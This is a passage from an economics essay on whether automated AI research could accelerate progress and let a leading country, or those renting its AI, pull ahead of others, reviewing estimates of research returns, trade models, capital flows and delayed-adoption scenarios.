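Even if AI did all the research, progress would accelerate only if λ + φ exceeded 1. Researchers usually write this condition in the equivalent form r > 1, where r = λ / (1 − φ). This form is useful because r can be estimated from history. When progress is steady, r equals the growth rate of ideas divided by the growth rate of research effort.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that AI efficiency has recently grown about 2.5-fold a year, while the number of researchers at the leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold. This gives an r of 1.07. Estimates from other data vary:

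| Evidence | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli's estimate | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer vision, first estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision, second estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only the range for language models excludes values below 1. All the estimates depend on the assumption that a relationship from a period when people did the research will hold when AI does it.

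Tadepalli adds another condition: AI must take over new kinds of research task quickly enough, or the tasks left to humans will hold back research. In Tadepalli's model, unlimited AI labour on half of all research tasks would raise research output only about sixfold. This condition is easier to meet because the length of task that AI can complete has doubled roughly every four months since 2023. Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations with varying assumptions. Tadepalli does not treat this share as a probability, and the model leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments.

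Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on Epoch AI's capabilities index made AI research at least 15% more productive. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, measured gains from AI in engineering were close to zero. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in the spring of 2026 Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Taken at face value, these figures imply a gain of about 9% per point, below the 15% threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is too high, but that the gain per point is rising.

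If the threshold were crossed, AI progress could speed up quickly. Chan and colleagues estimate that with full automation, an r between 1.2 and 1.9 and no other bottleneck, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half. The group includes OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, whose companies are trying to build such systems. At ten times today's pace, even a six-month lag would leave a country missing the equivalent of five years of progress at the current rate.

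Limits on computing power could keep a lead in AI from feeding on itself. If larger models need proportionally larger experiments, the limited data suggest that software improvements alone could not produce runaway progress. Many past improvements in AI software also helped mainly in very large training runs. According to Tadepalli, one group of researchers could account for a nearly 7,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, and changes of this kind contributed a factor of 2,700. If future ideas are similar, a country with few chips would gain little from them even if they leaked.

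An acceleration could also be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues think AI might improve rapidly at work that a computer can check, such as coding and mathematics, and much more slowly at everything else. The leader would then pull ahead in AI efficiency but hardly at all in productivity, because other work would hold output back. Benjamin Jones (2025) likewise treats the speed-up of any research field as depending on the share of its tasks that AI can perform, how well it performs them and how severe the remaining bottlenecks are. New cancer treatments, for example, would still have to wait for clinical trials.

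### Practice and data

A lead could also grow through practice. Kenneth Arrow's *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing* (1962) drew on the aircraft industry, where the labour needed for the Nth airframe of a given type fell in proportion to N^(−1/3), so each doubling of total production cut the labour needed per airframe by about a fifth. A country that has built eight times as many airframes as another needs half as much labour for the next one. But if both keep expanding their total production at the same percentage rate, the labour ratio stays the same. The gap widens only if the leader keeps winning a larger share of the orders.

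Trade can reinforce a country's technological lead, as Alwyn Young showed in *Learning by Doing and the Dynamic Effects of International Trade* (1991). In Young's model, learning eventually runs out for each product but spills over to newer ones. The more advanced country specialises in new products, where there is still much to learn, while the less advanced country makes older ones. The less advanced country's technology improves no faster under free trade than without trade, and possibly more slowly.

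Applied to AI, this means that people learn how to build the next models and chips in the countries that build the current ones. But the argument rests on the assumption that this learning stays inside a country's borders. AI engineers change employers and publish papers, and Chinese companies publish whole models. People also learn how to use AI wherever they work with it. A law firm in Toronto that works out how to check an AI agent's contract work keeps that knowledge in Toronto, whichever country the agent came from.

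User data could flow from the follower to the leader. When people correct a model or reject its answer, the developer may be able to use that feedback to train the next version. A country that rents its AI can therefore help improve a foreign company's product. The company keeps the data, but it sells the improved model to all its customers, so much of the benefit returns to users abroad.

The strength of this loop is hard to judge because Cunningham and colleagues found hardly any estimates of what AI companies spend on data. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to sustain even the present rate of progress beyond 2028, which should make other data more valuable. In coding and mathematics, however, models now learn without customers' involvement, by generating their own attempts and training on the ones that pass a test. In biology, the feedback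 has to come from real experiments, which hospitals and laboratories run in many countries. Those countries' governments could set the terms on which foreign developers use the results.

### Profits, investors and migrants

Better models bring in money, which buys more computing power, which makes the next models better. Cunningham and colleagues count this among the feedback loops that could add to the one in software. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but investors still pay for most of their spending, so chip purchases depend more on expected profits than on current ones.

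Loops that run through hardware could be stronger than the software loop. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives subjective odds of about 50% that software improvements alone would sustain an acceleration, 65% for better chip designs and 80% for producing more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines the technological loops with an economic one, in which higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and only 5% automation elsewhere lead to runaway growth within six years.

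The hardware loops are also slower, because someone has to build factories, data centres and power plants, and more of the money spent on them goes abroad. No country makes advanced chips alone, so part of every dollar that an American developer spends on computing goes to foreign suppliers. The finished chips, however, stay in the buyer's data centres, and the buyer can refuse to rent them out. Citizens of the leading country may also oppose construction. According to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite from *The Economist*, opponents of data centres helped to stop at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

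Capital and talented people tend to go where they earn most, so a boom in the leading country would attract both. If a Canadian pension fund pays for a data centre in Texas, the centre's output counts towards American GDP, but the fund's pensioners receive part of the income. Canada therefore falls further behind in output per hour than in income. Poor countries have few such funds, and Coefficient Giving's worry about rising interest rates matters more for them.

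When researchers emigrate, the country they leave loses their future ideas. With λ at 0.5, a country that lost a tenth of its researchers would produce about 5% fewer new ideas each year, and the leader's gain would be proportionally smaller if it already had many researchers. Some emigrants later return with what they have learned, which is one way ideas spread from the leader to other countries. If AI did most of the research, both effects would weaken, because it would matter less where the best researchers lived and those who returned would have less to bring home.

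### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

Together, these loops might let the country that leads in AI leave the rest of the world behind. Forethought examined how this could happen through economic growth alone, without conquest. The argument assumes AI can do all the work people do, including physical work. A country could then use its output to build more chips and robots, which would add labour and produce more output. Growth would speed up as the economy got larger. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, a 2023 review, finds that standard models of research-driven growth usually produce accelerating growth once output can buy more labour.

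Forethought's illustration uses the equation

output after t years = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

where Y₀ is the starting output and k is a constant. The growth rate is k times output, so a larger economy grows faster. Suppose that one country starts with an output of 100 and grows at 5%, and another starts with 80 and grows at 4%. The smaller economy is 20% behind at first, 33% behind after ten years and 71% behind after eighteen, though nobody has restricted its access to anything.

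The argument is weaker if countries trade, because the relevant economy is then the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if the other countries traded freely with one another and had the same AI, they would outgrow it. To outgrow the rest of the world, a country or bloc would first need more than half of world output. Forethought thinks this is possible. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a comparable rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

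No country is self-sufficient either. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to recreate the Dutch and Taiwanese parts of the chip industry. Forethought considers this a high but temporary cost, which a government determined to dominate might accept if its economy were doubling every year.

Physical inputs limit how fast the process could go. The world has about $400 trillion of productive capital. Forethought calculates that a company with a monopoly on the best AI, $1 trillion of capital and nine months before its rivals caught up would have to double its machines every month to overtake everyone else. It estimates that doubling would take about a year just after AI matches human workers. Forethought has since become less sceptical that a company could do this, because AI might improve a great deal before the race for machines began.

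The objection Forethought finds most convincing is that ideas spread. A follower can copy the leader's discoveries, buy its products and take them apart, train models on its models' answers, or spy. To outgrow the rest of the world, the leader would have to stop its own companies from selling to foreigners, which would make it poorer in the short run. Forethought concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the others, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself. The most likely version of that effort is an American-led bloc that tightens its export controls against authoritarian countries. Countries like Canada and Germany would then be inside the bloc, unless the events of June 2026 were a sign that Washington meant to define it more narrowly.

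How much the spread of ideas helps the follower depends on how fast they spread. For the two countries in the table, with λ + φ at 1.2, the follower would be at 62% of the leader's level in year five instead of 40%, and at 13% in year nine instead of 3%, if all of the leader's ideas reached it after six months. It would still fall further behind, because the leader makes more and more progress in six months. The spread of ideas would stop the divergence only if the delay shrank as the leader accelerated.

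More advanced AI could make it easier or harder for followers to copy the leader. The follower's own AI would also improve, and would presumably get faster at copying. But a LessWrong commenter on Forethought's essay argues that leaks and spying would stop once AI did the research, because no human would know the secrets. A company whose researchers were AIs in a data centre would have no employees to hire away, and its superior AI would make it harder to hack.

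Secrecy could also slow the leader. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) simulates competing blocs, none of which could sustain an acceleration alone. The leading blocs sustain one together by exchanging advances. The simulation illustrates a mechanism and does not estimate effects in real countries, but American developers do use foreign research. If r is as close to 1 as Tadepalli estimates, a leader that cut itself off might lose the acceleration it was trying to protect.

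### Building the best models or renting them

In these arguments the follower usually builds its own AI, but most countries do not and will rent it from companies abroad. Their position is different, and in some ways better, because they can buy the models that the leader's feedback loop produces without having a loop of their own. If the leader accelerates with λ + φ at 1.2 and sells each model abroad after three months, the renter's AI in year nine is at 33% of the leader's level, compared with 3% for a country that started a year late and develops all its AI itself.

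Countries that rent AI also own things that the country building it needs. Forethought gives the example of American AI instructing workers in German factories on how to make better robots. The workers, machines and resulting robots are in Germany, so productivity in German factories would rise along with productivity in the United States.

How much of that gain Germany keeps depends on the price. Suppose AI adds $100 to a German factory's output. A single seller might charge $90, leaving Germany $10, while competition between sellers might push the price down to $20, leaving Germany $80. If the split stays constant, the country that builds the AI is richer than the country that rents it, but their incomes grow at the same rate. The gap would widen if the sellers used their profits to buy the factories. Forethought raises this possibility but doesn't settle it.

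A country that rents access to frontier models depends on the seller's permission, which would become more valuable and perhaps harder to get if AI progress accelerated. Developers use their newest models internally before they sell them. In a fast-moving race, they would have reason to keep them for longer or to reserve scarce chips for their own research. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leader and a follower six months apart, and defines catch-up time as the number of months the leader could stop work and still be ahead. A renter with no developers of its own has essentially no catch-up time. If its suppliers stopped selling during an acceleration, each further month of delay would set it back more than the last.

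## What do models of the world economy predict?

Several groups of economists have used models of the world economy to forecast the effects of AI. Most expect AI to widen the gap between rich and poor countries, but few of their reasons have much to do with access to frontier models. Nobody can yet measure how fast AI research will accelerate, so they base their forecasts on things they can measure, such as what each country produces, how many of its firms use AI and whom it trades with. They put these numbers into a set of equations in which prices, wages and trade adjust until supply matches demand, and compare a world with AI to one without it.

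### Exposure, preparedness and access

In *The Global Impact of AI*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025) model countries that differ in exposure, preparedness and access. Exposure depends on what a country produces, since AI can do more for a bank than for a farm. Preparedness is a country's ability to build AI into its economy, and access covers the data and technologies it needs to do so. Cerutti and colleagues estimate that AI could raise growth more than twice as much in advanced economies as in low-income ones.

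Better preparedness and access would reduce this difference but probably not remove it, likely because exposure changes slowly. A country of small farms could get every new model on release day and still have little office work to use it for.

Even if AI raises growth twice as much in rich countries as in poor ones, the resulting gap can be small. If it added 0.6 percentage points a year to growth in rich countries and 0.3 points in poor ones, the poor countries would lose about 3% relative to the rich ones in ten years. If the difference in growth then disappeared, the loss would stay at about 3%. If the difference lasted another fifty years, the loss would reach 16% and keep growing. A ten-year forecast would be the same in both cases.

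Cerutti and colleagues also expect AI to have unusual effects on exchange rates. When factories become more productive, they usually push up wages throughout a country, so haircuts and other local services get more expensive there than abroad. AI could instead make local services cheaper because it has a large effect on them directly. Incomes compared at market exchange rates would then understate how far a rich country had pulled ahead.

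### One country without AI

The closest thing to a simulated cut-off comes from economists at the OECD and Harvard. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Meets Trade*, first estimate how much AI will raise productivity in each sector of each country over ten years:

sector's productivity gain = gain on a task AI helps with × share of tasks it helps with × rise in the share of firms using AI

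They assume that AI raises productivity on a task by 30%, the average of the three most precise experimental estimates. If AI helps with half of a sector's tasks and the share of firms using it rises by 40 percentage points, the sector becomes 6% more productive. If AI helps with only a tenth of the tasks, the gain is 1.2%. They forecast adoption from business surveys and from data on skills, innovation and digital infrastructure. In their central scenario, they assume that AI spreads about as fast as computers and the internet did.

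In that scenario, AI adds between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points a year to real income per person in OECD and G20 countries. After ten years, the country at the top of the range is almost 10% richer than it would have been without AI, and the one at the bottom is 1% richer. The United States is near the top, as are countries with many knowledge-intensive services, such as Switzerland and Britain, and countries well placed to adopt AI, such as Israel, South Korea and Sweden. The gains are about 50% larger if AI spreads as fast as mobile phones did, and about 40% smaller if it spreads as slowly as electricity did. Adoption explains more of the difference between countries than the mix of sectors does.

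These results are inputs to a model of world trade covering 76 economies, in which higher productivity lowers prices. A country that imports software, financial services or machine parts from heavy users of AI gets them more cheaply. For OECD members in Latin America and in Central and Eastern Europe, this trade accounts for up to half of the total gain from AI.

Filippucci and colleagues then calculated what would happen to each country if it did not adopt AI while all the others did. The country would still benefit from cheaper imports, but its own exporters would have to compete with foreign firms whose costs had fallen. For a country that spends 30% of its income on imports and earns the same amount from exports, the net effect is roughly

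change in real income = 30% × (change in export prices − change in import prices)

If import prices fall by 5% and export prices by 3%, the country is 0.6% richer. If export prices instead fall by 6%, it is 0.3% poorer. In the full model, countries that rely entirely on other countries' AI gain moderately. Exporters of knowledge-intensive services lose the most competitiveness, because AI lowers their rivals' costs the most. Switzerland would therefore risk larger losses from exclusion than a country that exports copper.

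This case is harsher than any restriction so far, because the country uses no AI, not even an old or open model. Even so, it would fall behind other countries without becoming much poorer than it is today. The gap would widen while the others adopted AI and stop widening once they had finished, because the economic model assumes a fixed gain per task.

Trade can also spread knowledge. A factory in Mexico that buys AI-based services from American suppliers may learn to use AI itself. Filippucci and colleagues assume much stronger learning of this kind than earlier research on the spread of innovation had found. In their model, this learning triples the productivity gains from AI in some Latin American countries and raises them by 30–40% in several Central and Eastern European ones, but has little effect elsewhere. The countries that gain most have close trade links with the United States or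 Western Europe, so they also have the most to lose if those links break.

The model leaves out the companies that make AI. It assumes that competition between them passes the gains on to customers through low prices. If one company had a monopoly on the best models, it could keep much of the gain, and countries that rent AI would do worse than the model predicts.

### Uneven exposure

Research at other institutions also suggests that rich countries will gain more, at least at first. *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies*, a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, reports that industries that rely on knowledge and skilled labour gain most from AI. Growth effects are also larger in countries with good digital infrastructure, clear regulation and skilled workers. The pattern holds after allowing for the use of robots. Emerging economies tend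 to have less of all three. The paper covers only the short run, so it can't show whether the gap would last.

The poorest countries have a similar problem. Chaar, Filippucci and colleagues point out in *AI and the global productivity divide* that most of the gains from AI occur in knowledge-intensive services, and low-income countries have few of these services.

Rich and poor countries differ much less in the share of jobs where AI could help workers than in the share where it could replace them. *AI offers lifeline to developing economies by accelerating growth* (IANS, 2026) reports World Bank estimates that AI could replace 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries and 14.2% in high-income ones. It could make workers meaningfully more productive in 16.2% of jobs in the poorer group and 18.7% in the richer one.

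The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* is more hopeful than the forecasts above. It recommends "small AI", cheap tools that work through text messages, voice calls or basic phones, for jobs such as medical screening and weather forecasts for farmers. These tools don't need a frontier model, so restricting access to frontier models would do little to stop their use. But they would not give a poor country the gains from full automation.

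Imam and Temple (2026) argue in another IMF paper, *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, that whether poor countries catch up depends less on access to AI than on their ability to use new knowledge productively. They call the divide "a conversion gap, not merely an access gap". If AI mainly helps people who are already skilled, the leading countries move ahead and the others don't catch up. AI narrows the gap only if it makes learning, checking and adapting new methods easier in the countries that are worst at them.

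Their evidence comes from how countries have moved up or down relative to one another. Schooling helped them predict these movements, but they did not conclude that countries below a certain level of schooling are bound to fall behind. This is a reason for caution about the minimum level that Benhabib and Spiegel estimated. Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson (2026), in *Technology and Economic Development*, also include a country's capacity to absorb technology in a model where firms behind the leader can quickly adopt its techniques.

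### Where the machines go

If AI helps existing workers, a country's gains depend largely on skills and organisation. If AI and robots replace workers, the gains depend more on how much machinery the country has. Investors decide where to put that machinery, and they may prefer rich countries even if every country can buy the same technology.

Coefficient Giving gives the example of a robot that costs $50,000 a year and replaces one worker. In Seattle, where the worker costs $65,000, the employer would save $15,000. In Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, where the worker costs $2,000, the employer would lose $48,000. The real difference is smaller than the difference in wages, because a worker in Malawi usually also produces less per year.

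A boom in rich countries can then draw investment out of poor ones. The model that Latham-Proença uses treats the economy as a list of tasks that either machines or people do. If machines do a fraction f of the tasks, output is

Y = (K / f)^f × (A × L / (1 − f))^(1 − f)

where K is the amount of capital, L the number of workers and A their productivity. It follows that one more unit of capital earns

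(f / ((1 − f) × k))^(1 − f)

where k is capital per worker, adjusted for productivity.

Suppose k is 10 and machines do a third of the tasks in both a rich and a poor country. Capital then earns 13.6% a year in each, before wear and tear. If AI lets machines do 40% of the tasks in the rich country, capital there earns 19.7%, and investors move money out of the poor country until capital earns 19.7% there too. If the rich country is large enough for its own return to stay the same, the poor country loses 43% of its capital, and its output and wages fall by 17%. Its national income still rises by about 4%, provided its own citizens owned the capital and now earn the higher return abroad.

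This would take years, because owners can't move a factory, but they can stop replacing its machines as they wear out. The loss could also be temporary. As people in the rich country build up more capital, the return there falls again, and investment in the poor country recovers. The loss is more likely to be permanent if robots mainly replace unskilled workers. Many poor countries export goods made with a lot of unskilled labour, and if robots in rich countries make the same goods more cheaply, the price of those exports falls permanently.

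In a later essay on remedies, *How to accelerate catch-up growth after transformative AI*, Latham-Proença (writing as Proenca, 2026) expects exporting to get harder for poor countries and capital to flow to rich ones. Growing by exporting goods made with cheap labour, as many countries have done since the Second World War, would probably stop working. Proenca therefore advises poor countries to help their firms acquire AI-enhanced machines, and argues that people who recommend buying shares in AI companies or sending workers abroad overlook this. In the example above, foreign shares would protect the country's income but would not bring back its factories.

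### A boom that arrives ten years late

Latham-Proença's main scenario, in which full automation raises growth in the leading economies to 18% within fifteen years and poor countries follow ten years later, has far larger effects than the IMF and OECD forecasts. The gap between a poor country that gets the boost late and the same country getting it at once depends on the extra growth that the prompt country has received in the past ten years:

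ln(prompt income ÷ delayed income) = sum of the yearly growth boosts over the past ten years

Automation follows an S-shaped curve, so little happens at first. By this formula, the delayed country is 4% poorer than the prompt one after five years, 29% after ten and 62% after fifteen. By year 25, the prompt country has had the full growth boost of 16 percentage points for ten years, while the delayed country is only just reaching it. The growth differences then add up to 10 × 0.16 = 1.6, so the prompt country is e^1.6, or 4.95, times as rich, and the delayed country has about a fifth of the income it could have had.

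For the 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries outside China, Coefficient Giving values the lost income over those 25 years at about $1.2 quadrillion in today's money, or eleven times the world's annual output. The estimated welfare loss falls by about 40% if the delay is five years instead of ten, by nearly half if full automation brings 10% growth instead of 18%, and by 60% if automation takes thirty years instead of fifteen.

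The 18% depends on how much people invest. With full automation, machines can build more machines, and the economy grows at

growth = share of output invested × yearly output per unit of capital − depreciation

The 18% comes from a simulation by Korinek and Suh. They assume that a machine worth $1 produces 50 cents of output a year and that 10% of capital wears out each year. In the simulation people invest 56% of output, so growth is 0.56 × 0.5 − 0.10 = 18%. If people invested only 25%, growth would be 2.5%. People would have good reason to invest more than that when returns were so high, but shortages of land, energy or materials could also keep growth lower. If AI greatly sped up research, growth could keep rising beyond 18%.

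The ten-year delay is also an estimate, based on earlier technologies. Latham-Proença puts the gap between early and late adopters at about six years for the internet and personal computers and eight for mobile phones, then adds two to four years because poor countries also use new technologies less intensively. In the model, the delay reflects local costs and shortages, not refusals to sell to poor countries.

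### Four things that could happen next

After year 25 the model holds the gap constant, so whether the gap would last depends on which of Coefficient Giving's four possible futures follows. The table assigns simple numbers to each future and shows how much poorer the delayed country would be than if it had adopted immediately.

| Year | Plateau: growth stays high | Fade: the boost ends after year 25 | Runaway: the boost rises by a further point each year | Convergence: the delayed country grows 3 points faster |
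|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 30 | 80% | 55% | 82% | 77% |
| 35 | 80% | 0% | 88% | 73% |
| 50 | 80% | 0% | 97% | 57% |

The plateau scenario leaves a gap in productivity levels between countries, and that gap keeps widening only under runaway growth. Coefficient Giving adds that a country far ahead during runaway growth might gain enough power to set rules for everyone else, which would make its advantage last for political as well as economic reasons. The organization also considers a future so rich that differences in income stop mattering.

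Coefficient Giving hopes for convergence but does not expect it. Convergence would require growth to come from ideas that poor countries can copy freely. If growth comes from robots and power stations, poor countries have to pay whoever owns them. Even with the generous 3-point advantage in the table, the gap would not close until about year 78.

An access restriction is closer to a nine-month delay, which leaves a country 11% poorer if growth levels off. If the boost fades, the gap disappears nine months after the leader's boom ends. If the country converges at 3 points a year, the gap closes in four years. The gap keeps growing only in the runaway case, where it reaches 26% by year 50.

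### Objections

Many economists doubt that AI will cause such a boom. Coefficient Giving replies that people who expected powerful AI have made better predictions over the past five years than the sceptics. They did better at predicting what AI can do, but that is weaker evidence about growth. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep growing explosively, yet consider growth above 10% in the next 10–15 years extremely unlikely. They think 4–5% is a more reasonable forecast for advanced economies, and note that Anthropic's own economic model reaches double digits only in its "extreme" scenario.

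If growth in the leading economies rose only to 5%, rather than 18%, the ten-year delay would leave a poor country 26% poorer than prompt adoption would, instead of 80%. A nine-month delay would leave it 2.2% poorer. Coefficient Giving responds that 18% growth applies only if machines take over all tasks, and that readers who expect less automation can lower the share of tasks that machines do. The disagreement is therefore more about how far automation will go than about poor countries.

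The boom might also be limited to office work. Coefficient Giving concedes that its argument would then be much less important. Poor countries have many young workers and could specialise in physical work for export while rich countries automated their offices. The scenario therefore depends on both better AI models and robots that can do nearly all physical work, from cooking to construction.

Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft of the essay, thinks a ten-year delay is too optimistic. In many poor countries, the use of electricity and computers levelled off below rich-country levels instead of reaching them later. Countries that did catch up often began with low-wage exports, and AI might take that work away. Coefficient Giving agrees that the assumption is probably too optimistic and that a lower ceiling on automation would make the outlook worse.

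A lower ceiling on automation also turns the income gap between countries into a widening one, even without runaway growth. Suppose machines eventually take over all tasks in the leading country but only three quarters of them in a poor one. By the model's formula, the leader then grows at 18% a year and the poor country at 12.1%. The poor country's income relative to the leader's halves about every twelve years for as long as the boom lasts.

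Coefficient Giving takes three other, more hopeful objections seriously but thinks none is strong enough to change its conclusion. The first is that AI itself could speed up adoption, for example by helping a Nigerian company run a chemical plant for which it can't find enough engineers. The second is that demand from booming economies could raise poor countries' exports. Coefficient Giving expects extra demand mainly for minerals, energy and tourism, because automated factories in rich countries would compete with poor countries' manufacturing. The third is that rich countries might regulate AI so strictly that poorer ones adopt it sooner, but it argues that competition between the United States, China and Europe discourages strict rules.

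These replies are plausible, but Coefficient Giving doesn't test them with numbers, and the model leaves out trade, migration and capital flows between countries. Latham-Proença also acknowledges that firms adopted tractors and telephones for fairly ordinary profits. The far larger profits of an AI boom could lead firms to adopt AI faster, unless a shortage of power, skills or machines held them back.

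### Does the quality of AI differ between countries?

To show that weaker access leaves a country behind, a model would have to compare otherwise similar countries that have AI of different quality. Most of these models instead assume that every country has the same AI, and vary how well, how much or how soon each country uses it.

| Model | What differs between countries | Quality of AI |
|---|---|---|
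| Cerutti and colleagues | Exposure, preparedness, access to data and technologies | May differ as part of access |
| Filippucci and colleagues | Sectors, adoption, trade | The same everywhere |
| Latham-Proença | Date at which automation arrives | The same, but later in poor countries |

Cerutti and colleagues come closest to answering this question, because they model access separately. But access in their model covers data and technologies in general, so their result does not isolate the effect of using last year's AI model instead of this year's. Filippucci and colleagues vary how capable AI is, but for all countries at once.

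Their formula can still give a rough estimate of the losses from a restriction. In Merali's trend, each year of model progress cuts the time tasks take by 8%, so a model nine months older would lower the gain per task from 30% to about 22%. A country at the top of the OECD range would then gain about 0.70 points a year from AI instead of 0.95, and after ten years it would be 2.5% poorer than with full access. If models improved twice as fast, the gain per task would fall to 14% and the country would be about 5% poorer. These figures ignore changes in trade. In both cases, the country would still gain far more from AI than the countries at the bottom of the range, which use little AI or have few tasks it can help with.

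Trade barriers could do more damage than a restriction on models. In a country that gets half of its AI gain through trade, the nine-month lag would reduce only the domestic half, so the total gain would fall by about 13%. Barriers that eliminated the half from trade would cut the total gain by 50%. Filippucci and colleagues warn that restrictive trade policies or a fragmented market for AI models would make trade less helpful than they estimate, and recommend low barriers to digital trade. They also see open-source models as a way to spread AI to places that can't get the top models.

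In Latham-Proença's model, the effect of a restriction depends on whether it delays automation or permanently limits how much a country can automate. If open models can do what frontier models could do nine months ago, the restricted country automates the same tasks nine months later. The limit would be permanent only if no model the country could get would ever be able to do some tasks, for example because open models had stopped improving or the work needed more computing power than the country could obtain. The country would then grow more slowly than the leader even if its firms were just as good at using AI.
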